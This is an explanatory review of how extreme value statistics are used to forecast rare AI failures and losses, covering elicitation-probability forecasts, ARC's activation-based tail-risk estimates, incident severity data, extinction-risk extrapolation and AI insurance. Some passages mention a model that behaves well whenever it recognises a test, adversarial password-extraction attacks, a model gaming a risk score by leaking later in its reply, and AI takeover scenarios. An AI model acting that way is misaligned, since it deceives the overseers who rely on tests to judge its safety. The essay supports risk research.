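The noise comes from the randomness of the highest scores and, after adjusting for the slope of the tail, is the same for every model. On average, it makes forecasts too high. With 1,000 test queries, the method assumes that 1 query in 1,001 would reach the highest score, but the true figure, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is about 1 in 1,780. For the tenth-highest score, the method assumes 1 in 100, and the true average is about 1 in 105. The ten highest scores therefore span a wider range of rarity than the method assumes, so it overestimates how fast scores rise as queries get rarer. This may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. A different rule for assigning rarities removes the average bias but not the random error.

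The curvature term arises when the tail is not exactly exponential. If the tail is lighter than exponential, the scores climb more slowly than the line and the forecast is too high. A heavier tail makes the forecast too low.

The last term matters most for safety. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of a kind much riskier than the rest. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of a million will contain about a hundred. If the test set contains none, the line describes only the common kinds, and the forecast can be far too low. A more flexible curve would not solve this, because a model's scores on common queries may carry no information about its scores on rare ones. The limit theorems still hold for such a mixture, but they describe the worst failures only once the sample is large enough to include the rare kind.

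Schwarzer and Niekum then tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Here p was the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, although the deployment set was only about eight times the size of the test set. Jones and colleagues had generated their queries from a few templates, so their test sets were less likely to lack a whole kind of query. That could explain why their forecasts did not have the same bias.

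The shape of the tail depends on the model, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model to make its worst scores easier to forecast. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, forecast the worst scores in the deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the squared forecast error. They first tested this on a small language model that had to keep a password secret. Computer-optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. This fine-tuning cut the squared error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training the model to leak less. In a second setting, where an agent had to cross a grid that occasionally contained many traps, it cut the error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training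 to earn more reward (15).

These results are promising but easy to overrate, because Schwarzer and Niekum built both settings so that the original forecast would usually fail. Cutting the squared error by a factor of 60 also cuts the error itself by a factor of roughly 8. On the WildChat prompts, a version of the training that changes the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. Training can also make a model more predictable by making it less safe. In one run with a fixed split and no restriction on how the error could shrink, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore uses only the parts of the training signal that lower a query's risk.

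Schwarzer and Niekum acknowledge several other limits. They trained models of at most 8 billion parameters, used natural prompts from only one dataset, and scored risk by a single word or a single game. Training against a risk score can also make it a worse measure, since a model might learn to leak the password later in its reply. They checked for this by sampling thousands of longer replies and found no leaks. Most seriously, they tested new queries only of the kinds used in training. A developer needs examples of a rare kind of failure to train on, so the method offers little protection against kinds nobody has thought of.

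### Estimating risk without failing inputs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output without having to find an input that causes one. A particular worry is a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Such a model could score low for harmful behaviour on every test but still have a small chance of mistaking a test for real use. Analysing its internal workings might detect that chance.

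The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* sketches a way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from a network's activations. The method starts with a simple description of the input distribution, such as a multivariate normal, and calculates the best approximation to the distribution of activations at each successive layer. The final layers belong to a detector that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, so the distribution of its output gives the estimated probability of a catastrophe. Suppose that a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1 input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability is 10^−40, which is far too low to detect by sampling. If they tend to occur together, it could be as high as 1 in 100, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how well the analysis captures the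 correlations between features.

So far this approach has not beaten importance sampling, which does search for failing inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024) compared the two on small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The rare event was the model choosing a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely next one. According to a later talk, *Low probability estimation*, ARC's methods still did better than plain sampling, and the team has since moved to theoretical work on simpler networks.

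### A comparison with traffic near misses

Traffic engineers also have to predict failures that are rare in their data. A single junction may have too few crashes to analyse, so they record near misses. They often measure these by time-to-collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes how to fit a GPD to the negatives of these times, so that more dangerous encounters have higher values and a crash is at zero. Engineers can then estimate the probability of a crash from the fitted tail, without any crash records.

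The answer is sensitive to ξ here too. Suppose near misses are encounters below 1.5 seconds and σ is 0.3 seconds. About 1 near miss in 150 would be a crash if ξ = 0, and about 1 in 1,000 if ξ = −0.1. If ξ = −0.2, crashes would be impossible. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applied extreme value models to sensor data from Waymo's self-driving cars and found the estimates reasonably precise, although some severe near misses fell outside the predicted intervals.

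An elicitation probability similarly measures closeness to failure, and it can also miss failures that come without warning. A driver who falls asleep may crash without any earlier near misses, just as a rare kind of query may cause failures that could not be predicted from the test scores. Traffic engineers can at least check their predictions against later crash records. AI developers could check theirs by monitoring real use, if they can recognise failures when they occur.

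Even an accurate forecast of AI failures gives only the probability of a defined behaviour. In the main tests by Jones and colleagues, that behaviour was producing one exact sentence, and in the WildChat tests it was starting with an offensive word. The forecast counts a harmful answer as one failure whether it repeats textbook information or supplies the one step an attacker was missing. Because an elicitation probability cannot exceed 1, the expected number of failures among n queries is at most n, however heavy the tail of the scores, but the harm from each failure has no such built-in limit.

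## Modelling the severity of AI incidents and catastrophic losses

To fit a GPD to the harm from AI incidents, an analyst would need a list of losses, like the Danish fire losses, measured in money, deaths or some other unit. Experts and members of the public voluntarily submit reports of harm from AI to the AI Incident Database. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify these incidents by cause and type of risk, and to rate the severity of the harm.

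### What the incident data record

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) describes a June 2026 version of the tracker with 1,498 incidents. Each incident has ratings from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and privacy harm, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and only ten have a 5.

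These ratings rank incidents without showing how far apart they are, and the shape parameter ξ depends on those distances. Suppose each step up the scale is ten times rarer. If each step also means ten times the loss, the losses have a power-law tail with ξ = 1. If each step means a hundred times the loss, ξ = 2. If each step adds the same amount, the tail is exponential and ξ = 0. Fitting a GPD to the ratings themselves would not help, because the scale stops at 5 even if the harm has no upper limit.

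Giudici and colleagues instead measure how unevenly the incidents are spread across the severity levels, which doesn't require distances between the levels. Environmental harm scores highest on their main index, probably because nearly all of its ratings are at the lowest level. They point out that a high value does not mean the harm is more severe.

Selective reporting can also distort the tail. If losses have a tail index of 1.5, and an incident's chance of reaching the database grows with the square root of the loss, the recorded losses will have a tail index of 1. The mean loss will then appear infinite when it is finite. This bias would disappear above the size at which every incident makes the news, but some serious incidents may never do so. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that companies settle many cases out of court and that AI agents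 often fail silently, giving wrong answers that look plausible.

The technology is also changing quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. They warn that these data are noisy. The largest reported losses grew over a similar period. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025, the solar company Wolf River Electric was suing Google over false statements in AI search results that allegedly cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars.

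Trout and colleagues see signs in such cases that the tail is becoming heavier. But record losses would grow even if the tail stayed the same, because more incidents give more chances for an extreme loss. With ξ = 1, the typical size of the largest loss is proportional to the number of losses, so if that number doubled every year, the largest loss would typically be eight times as large after three years. The increase from a case about one refund policy to cases involving tens of millions of dollars is much larger than that, but a few prominent lawsuits cannot show whether the tail has become heavier.

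Neither Giudici and colleagues nor Trout and colleagues report a GPD fitted to AI losses in money or deaths. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) recommends a GPD tail for AI companies, but to model the cost of serving heavy users.

### Scoring the severity of model errors

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by grading errors in a controlled test. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, gave 10,000 factual questions to each of 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Other language models scored the answers from 0 for a correct answer to 4 for a confident fabrication, in steps of 0.5. Wang then applied the Gutenberg–Richter law, which seismologists use for earthquakes:

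log₁₀ N(m) = a − bm,

where N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m. If b = 1, raising the severity by one point makes errors ten times rarer. A smaller b means a heavier tail.

For earthquakes, this law implies a power law in energy, because magnitude is a logarithmic measure of energy. Wang's scores have no known conversion into harm, so the same straight line would not imply a power law in harm. A pure power law was not the best fit for any model. A stretched exponential, here one that falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential, fitted 13 models best, while a truncated power law and an ordinary exponential each fitted four best. Wang acknowledges that a bounded scale with only eight levels above zero cannot show how a tail behaves at extreme values.

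Wang also tested extrapolation by fitting the line to errors on easy questions and using it to predict how many errors on hard questions would score 3 or more. The predictions were within a factor of 1.5 for only four of the 21 models and too low for the other 17. The average slopes were similar for easy and hard questions (0.92 and 0.96), so the forecasts failed mainly because hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity. Forecasts fail in a similar way when a test set lacks a whole kind of query.

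Several other checks also failed. Merging the nine levels of the scale into five barely preserved the ranking of models by b (the rank correlation was 0.16, and the target was 0.85). Larger models of the standard "dense" design appeared to have heavier tails, but the relationship reversed when Wang fitted every model's errors from a severity of 1.5 upwards.

The best-supported result is that models with similar error rates can differ in how severe their errors are. With the AI judges' scores and the same cutoff for every model, 22 to 38 of the 210 model pairs had similar error rates but clearly different slopes at cutoffs from 1.5 to 2.5. At a cutoff of 3, only two pairs did, so there is little evidence of this difference among the worst errors.

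### Losses from crossing a critical threshold

Theory might establish the shape of the tail if data cannot. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) considers an AI system with a randomly varying control parameter a, which might represent computing power or the intensity of attacks. The system is safe and causes no loss while a is below a critical value c, but moves to a harmful state when a exceeds c. Perrier argues that the resulting losses have a Pareto-like tail.

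This works if the loss grows without limit as a approaches c from above. Suppose the loss is Y = (a − c)^(−k), with k > 0. Then Y exceeds y only when a lies between c and c + y^(−1/k). For large y this interval is very narrow, so its probability is roughly its width times f(c), the probability density of a at the threshold:

P(Y > y) ≈ f(c) · y^(−1/k).

The losses have a power-law tail with ξ = k for any distribution of a with a continuous, positive density at c. As first posted, Perrier's theorem has the inequality reversed, so the probability of an extreme loss does not fall to zero. Oddly, the corrected version implies that barely crossing the threshold causes more harm than crossing it by a wide margin.

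Perrier's own example does not behave like this. It is a fold, a standard form in catastrophe theory (the mathematics of sudden changes between stable states), with the potential V(x) = x³ − ax. The stable state is where the slope 3x² − a is zero and x is positive, so x = √(a/3). The critical value is a = 0, and x grows from zero as the square root of a. If the loss equals x,

P(Y > y) = P(a > 3y²).

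Large losses now require large values of the control parameter a, so the tail of the losses depends on the tail of a. If a has a power-law tail with ξ = 0.5, the losses have ξ = 0.25. If a has an exponential tail, the losses have a tail lighter than exponential. The model therefore replaces an unknown distribution of losses with an unknown distribution of a, and Perrier does not specify what a is.

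Crossing a threshold could also move a system to nearly the same state every time, far from where it started. Losses would then cluster around one large value, and data on smaller losses would be of little use in estimating how likely that large loss was. Whether AI takeover would follow this pattern is central to a dispute over the risk of extinction.

### Extrapolating from past catastrophes

Power laws fitted to deaths per war have an average tail index of about 1.6. With this index, a catastrophe that kills at least a given number of people has a 2.5% chance (10^−1.6) of killing at least ten times as many. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 6% chance of killing everyone in the next ten years. If AI catastrophes followed the same power law, the chance of one killing at least a tenth of humanity in that time would be 0.06/0.0251, or 239%, which is impossible.

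Vasco Grilo takes this impossible result as evidence against high estimates of extinction risk. He argues more generally in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024) that extraordinary evidence would be needed to believe that an AI, biological or nuclear conflict had a decent chance of causing extinction.

The 239% figure depends heavily on the tail index. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* finds an index of about 1 for past catastrophes that killed over 1% of people, which would reduce 239% to 60%. A figure of 60% is possible, but still far above the historical rate. Catastrophes that killed a tenth of humanity occurred about once in 500 years, or 2% per decade, and extending the same curve to catastrophes that kill everyone gives only 0.2% per decade.

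Critics reply that AI takeover need not follow this curve. An AI that took control might kill everyone or no one, so the chance that at least a tenth of humanity dies could be barely more than 6%. The calculation shows that a 6% chance of extinction is incompatible with a single power law of index 1.6, but it does not show whether the estimate or the power law is wrong.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a sudden takeover with an accumulation of smaller, connected disruptions that eventually pass a critical point. In the second case, smaller harms would be useful warnings, but they would not be independent draws, because each disruption could make the next one more likely or more damaging.

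Another reply is that a very low estimate from one model should have little effect on the final answer unless that model is almost certainly right. Suppose an analyst is 99% confident in a power law that gives a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, and 1% confident in a model that gives a 6% chance. The weighted average is 0.06%, nearly all of it from the second model. Uncertainty about the tail index has a similar effect. With an index of 1.6, a catastrophe that kills at least 0.01% of humanity has a 1 in 2.5 million chance of killing everyone. If indices of 1.6 and 1 are equally likely, the average chance is about 1 in 20,000.

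Grilo's fits to conflict deaths are similarly sensitive to the choice of model. Grilo fitted 111 types of distribution to the tenth of years from 1400 to 2000 in which conflicts killed the largest share of the world's population. Across these fits, the median estimate of the annual chance of extinction was zero, but the 95th percentile was 5%. The GPD gave 0.035%, or about 3.4% per century. Grilo puts more weight on Pareto distributions fitted only to the most extreme years, and the fit to the worst 32 years gives about 1 in 110 billion per year.

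That last figure is much less certain than it looks. Early records are incomplete, so Grilo multiplied recorded deaths in the early 17th century by about 12, based on an admitted guess by Peter Brecke, who compiled the data. This adjustment shifts the worst years from the two world wars to the Thirty Years' War. A long war also contributes many bad years, so the 32 years may represent only a few independent events. Even in the worst year, war killed only about 1% of humanity, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of about 100.

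Grilo partly attributes the rapid thinning of the tail above 0.1% of humanity to the fact that deaths cannot exceed the world's population. Cirillo and Taleb's correction for bank losses can be used to check this, with the world population H as the upper limit. Apart from a small adjustment for the threshold, it replaces a death toll y with

z = −H log(1 − y/H).

A toll of 1% of humanity becomes 1.005%, so the limit cannot explain a change at 0.1%.

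The correction matters much more for larger tolls. A toll of 90% of humanity becomes 2.3H, and a toll of 100% becomes infinite, so literal extinction has a probability of zero. If extinction instead means fewer than 5,000 survivors out of 8 billion, and z has a tail index of 1.6, a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity has a 0.04% chance of causing extinction, compared with 2.5% without the correction. The correction makes each additional percentage point of deaths harder to reach than the last, which is plausible for wars and epidemics, but perhaps not for an AI that is trying to kill everyone.

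Historical records also leave out any event that would have left no observers. Grilo dismisses an extinction risk of 5% per year because humanity would have had only a 1 in 28 trillion chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000. But people can examine the record only if humanity survived, so it is debatable how much they can infer from its survival. Survival would be weak evidence against smaller risks in any case, because humanity would have had a 53% chance of surviving six centuries even with a 10% risk per century. The period also predates advanced AI.

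### How insurers handle tails they cannot estimate

Insurers already bear some of this risk. Trout and colleagues, many of whom work for insurers or brokers, report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. They argue that conventional actuarial models will always lag behind the technology, because the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles about every four months. A one-year policy therefore spans about three doublings. By the time an insurer had enough large losses to estimate ξ, many of those losses would have come from obsolete systems.

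Many losses may also occur at once, since three companies provide the models for over 80% of deployments. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, claims average $10 million a year and exceed $19 million less than once in 200 years. Now suppose 900 of the customers rely on three AI providers, 300 on each, and lose money only when their provider fails. If each provider has a 1% chance of failing each year, claims still average $10 million a year, but the level they exceed once in 200 years is about $300 million.

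In 97% of years no provider fails and claims average only $1 million, so the portfolio can look safe for decades. A GPD fitted to individual claims would not capture the danger, because no single claim exceeds $1 million. Trout and colleagues note that many developers keep a backup provider, which reduces the risk from one company's failure. A backup would not help against a weakness that all the models share. For now, insurers protect themselves mainly by excluding large failures of AI providers and limiting cover to tens of millions of dollars.

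To expand insurance cover, Trout and colleagues recommend catastrophe scenarios like those insurers use for cyberattacks. Each scenario would define an event, trace how losses spread and estimate their size. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how modellers can break a scenario into steps and estimate the probability of each. This makes the assumptions visible and does not require a record of past catastrophes, but it leaves out any scenario that nobody has thought of.

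The steps may also depend on one another. If five safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing independently, all five fail together in 1 in 100,000 cases. Adding a 1% chance of a single flaw that defeats them all raises that to about 1 in 100. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, where attackers learn from their first hundred failures, so treating each attempt as independent underestimates the chance that one eventually succeeds.

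Where data are scarce, modellers often ask experts to estimate probabilities. Touzet and colleagues recommend training experts in calibration and using diverse panels, partly because people tend to overestimate the likelihood of events that come easily to mind. Modellers can then run thousands of simulations, drawing each uncertain quantity from a range of values. The simulations show how the experts' uncertainty affects the result, but they cannot correct a mistake that all the experts share.

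Expert judgement has worked for at least one new technology. Trout and colleagues say that insurers in the 1970s priced the risk of nuclear accidents accurately with very little data, helped by engineers and on-site inspections. But they estimate that the cycle of development, deployment and learning takes about 50 years for nuclear plants and eight months for AI agents, so AI insurers would have to update their judgements far more often.

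Trout and colleagues expect almost no private cover for losses above about $50 billion. Investors could take on some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which lose value if a specified disaster occurs. But these bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover, and someone must still estimate the risk. Trout and colleagues also suggest a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, with a government backstop above it. The US system for nuclear accidents is similar. Private insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest.

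Such limits make the insurers' expected losses finite even when the tail has an infinite mean. If losses start at $1 million and follow a Pareto distribution with ξ = 1, then under the nuclear limits each loss would cost private insurers $7.2 million on average and the industry another $3.3 million, while the government's expected cost would be infinite. In practice, the total wealth at risk would limit the government's expected cost, but it would still be hard to estimate, as with bank losses.

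Insurance and backstops can also make disasters more likely. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses moral hazard, where companies take less care because they are insured, and "charity hazard", where they take less care because they expect a government rescue. A government could counter this by requiring safety measures and charging developers for the backstop, but it would need an estimate of the extreme losses to set a fair price.
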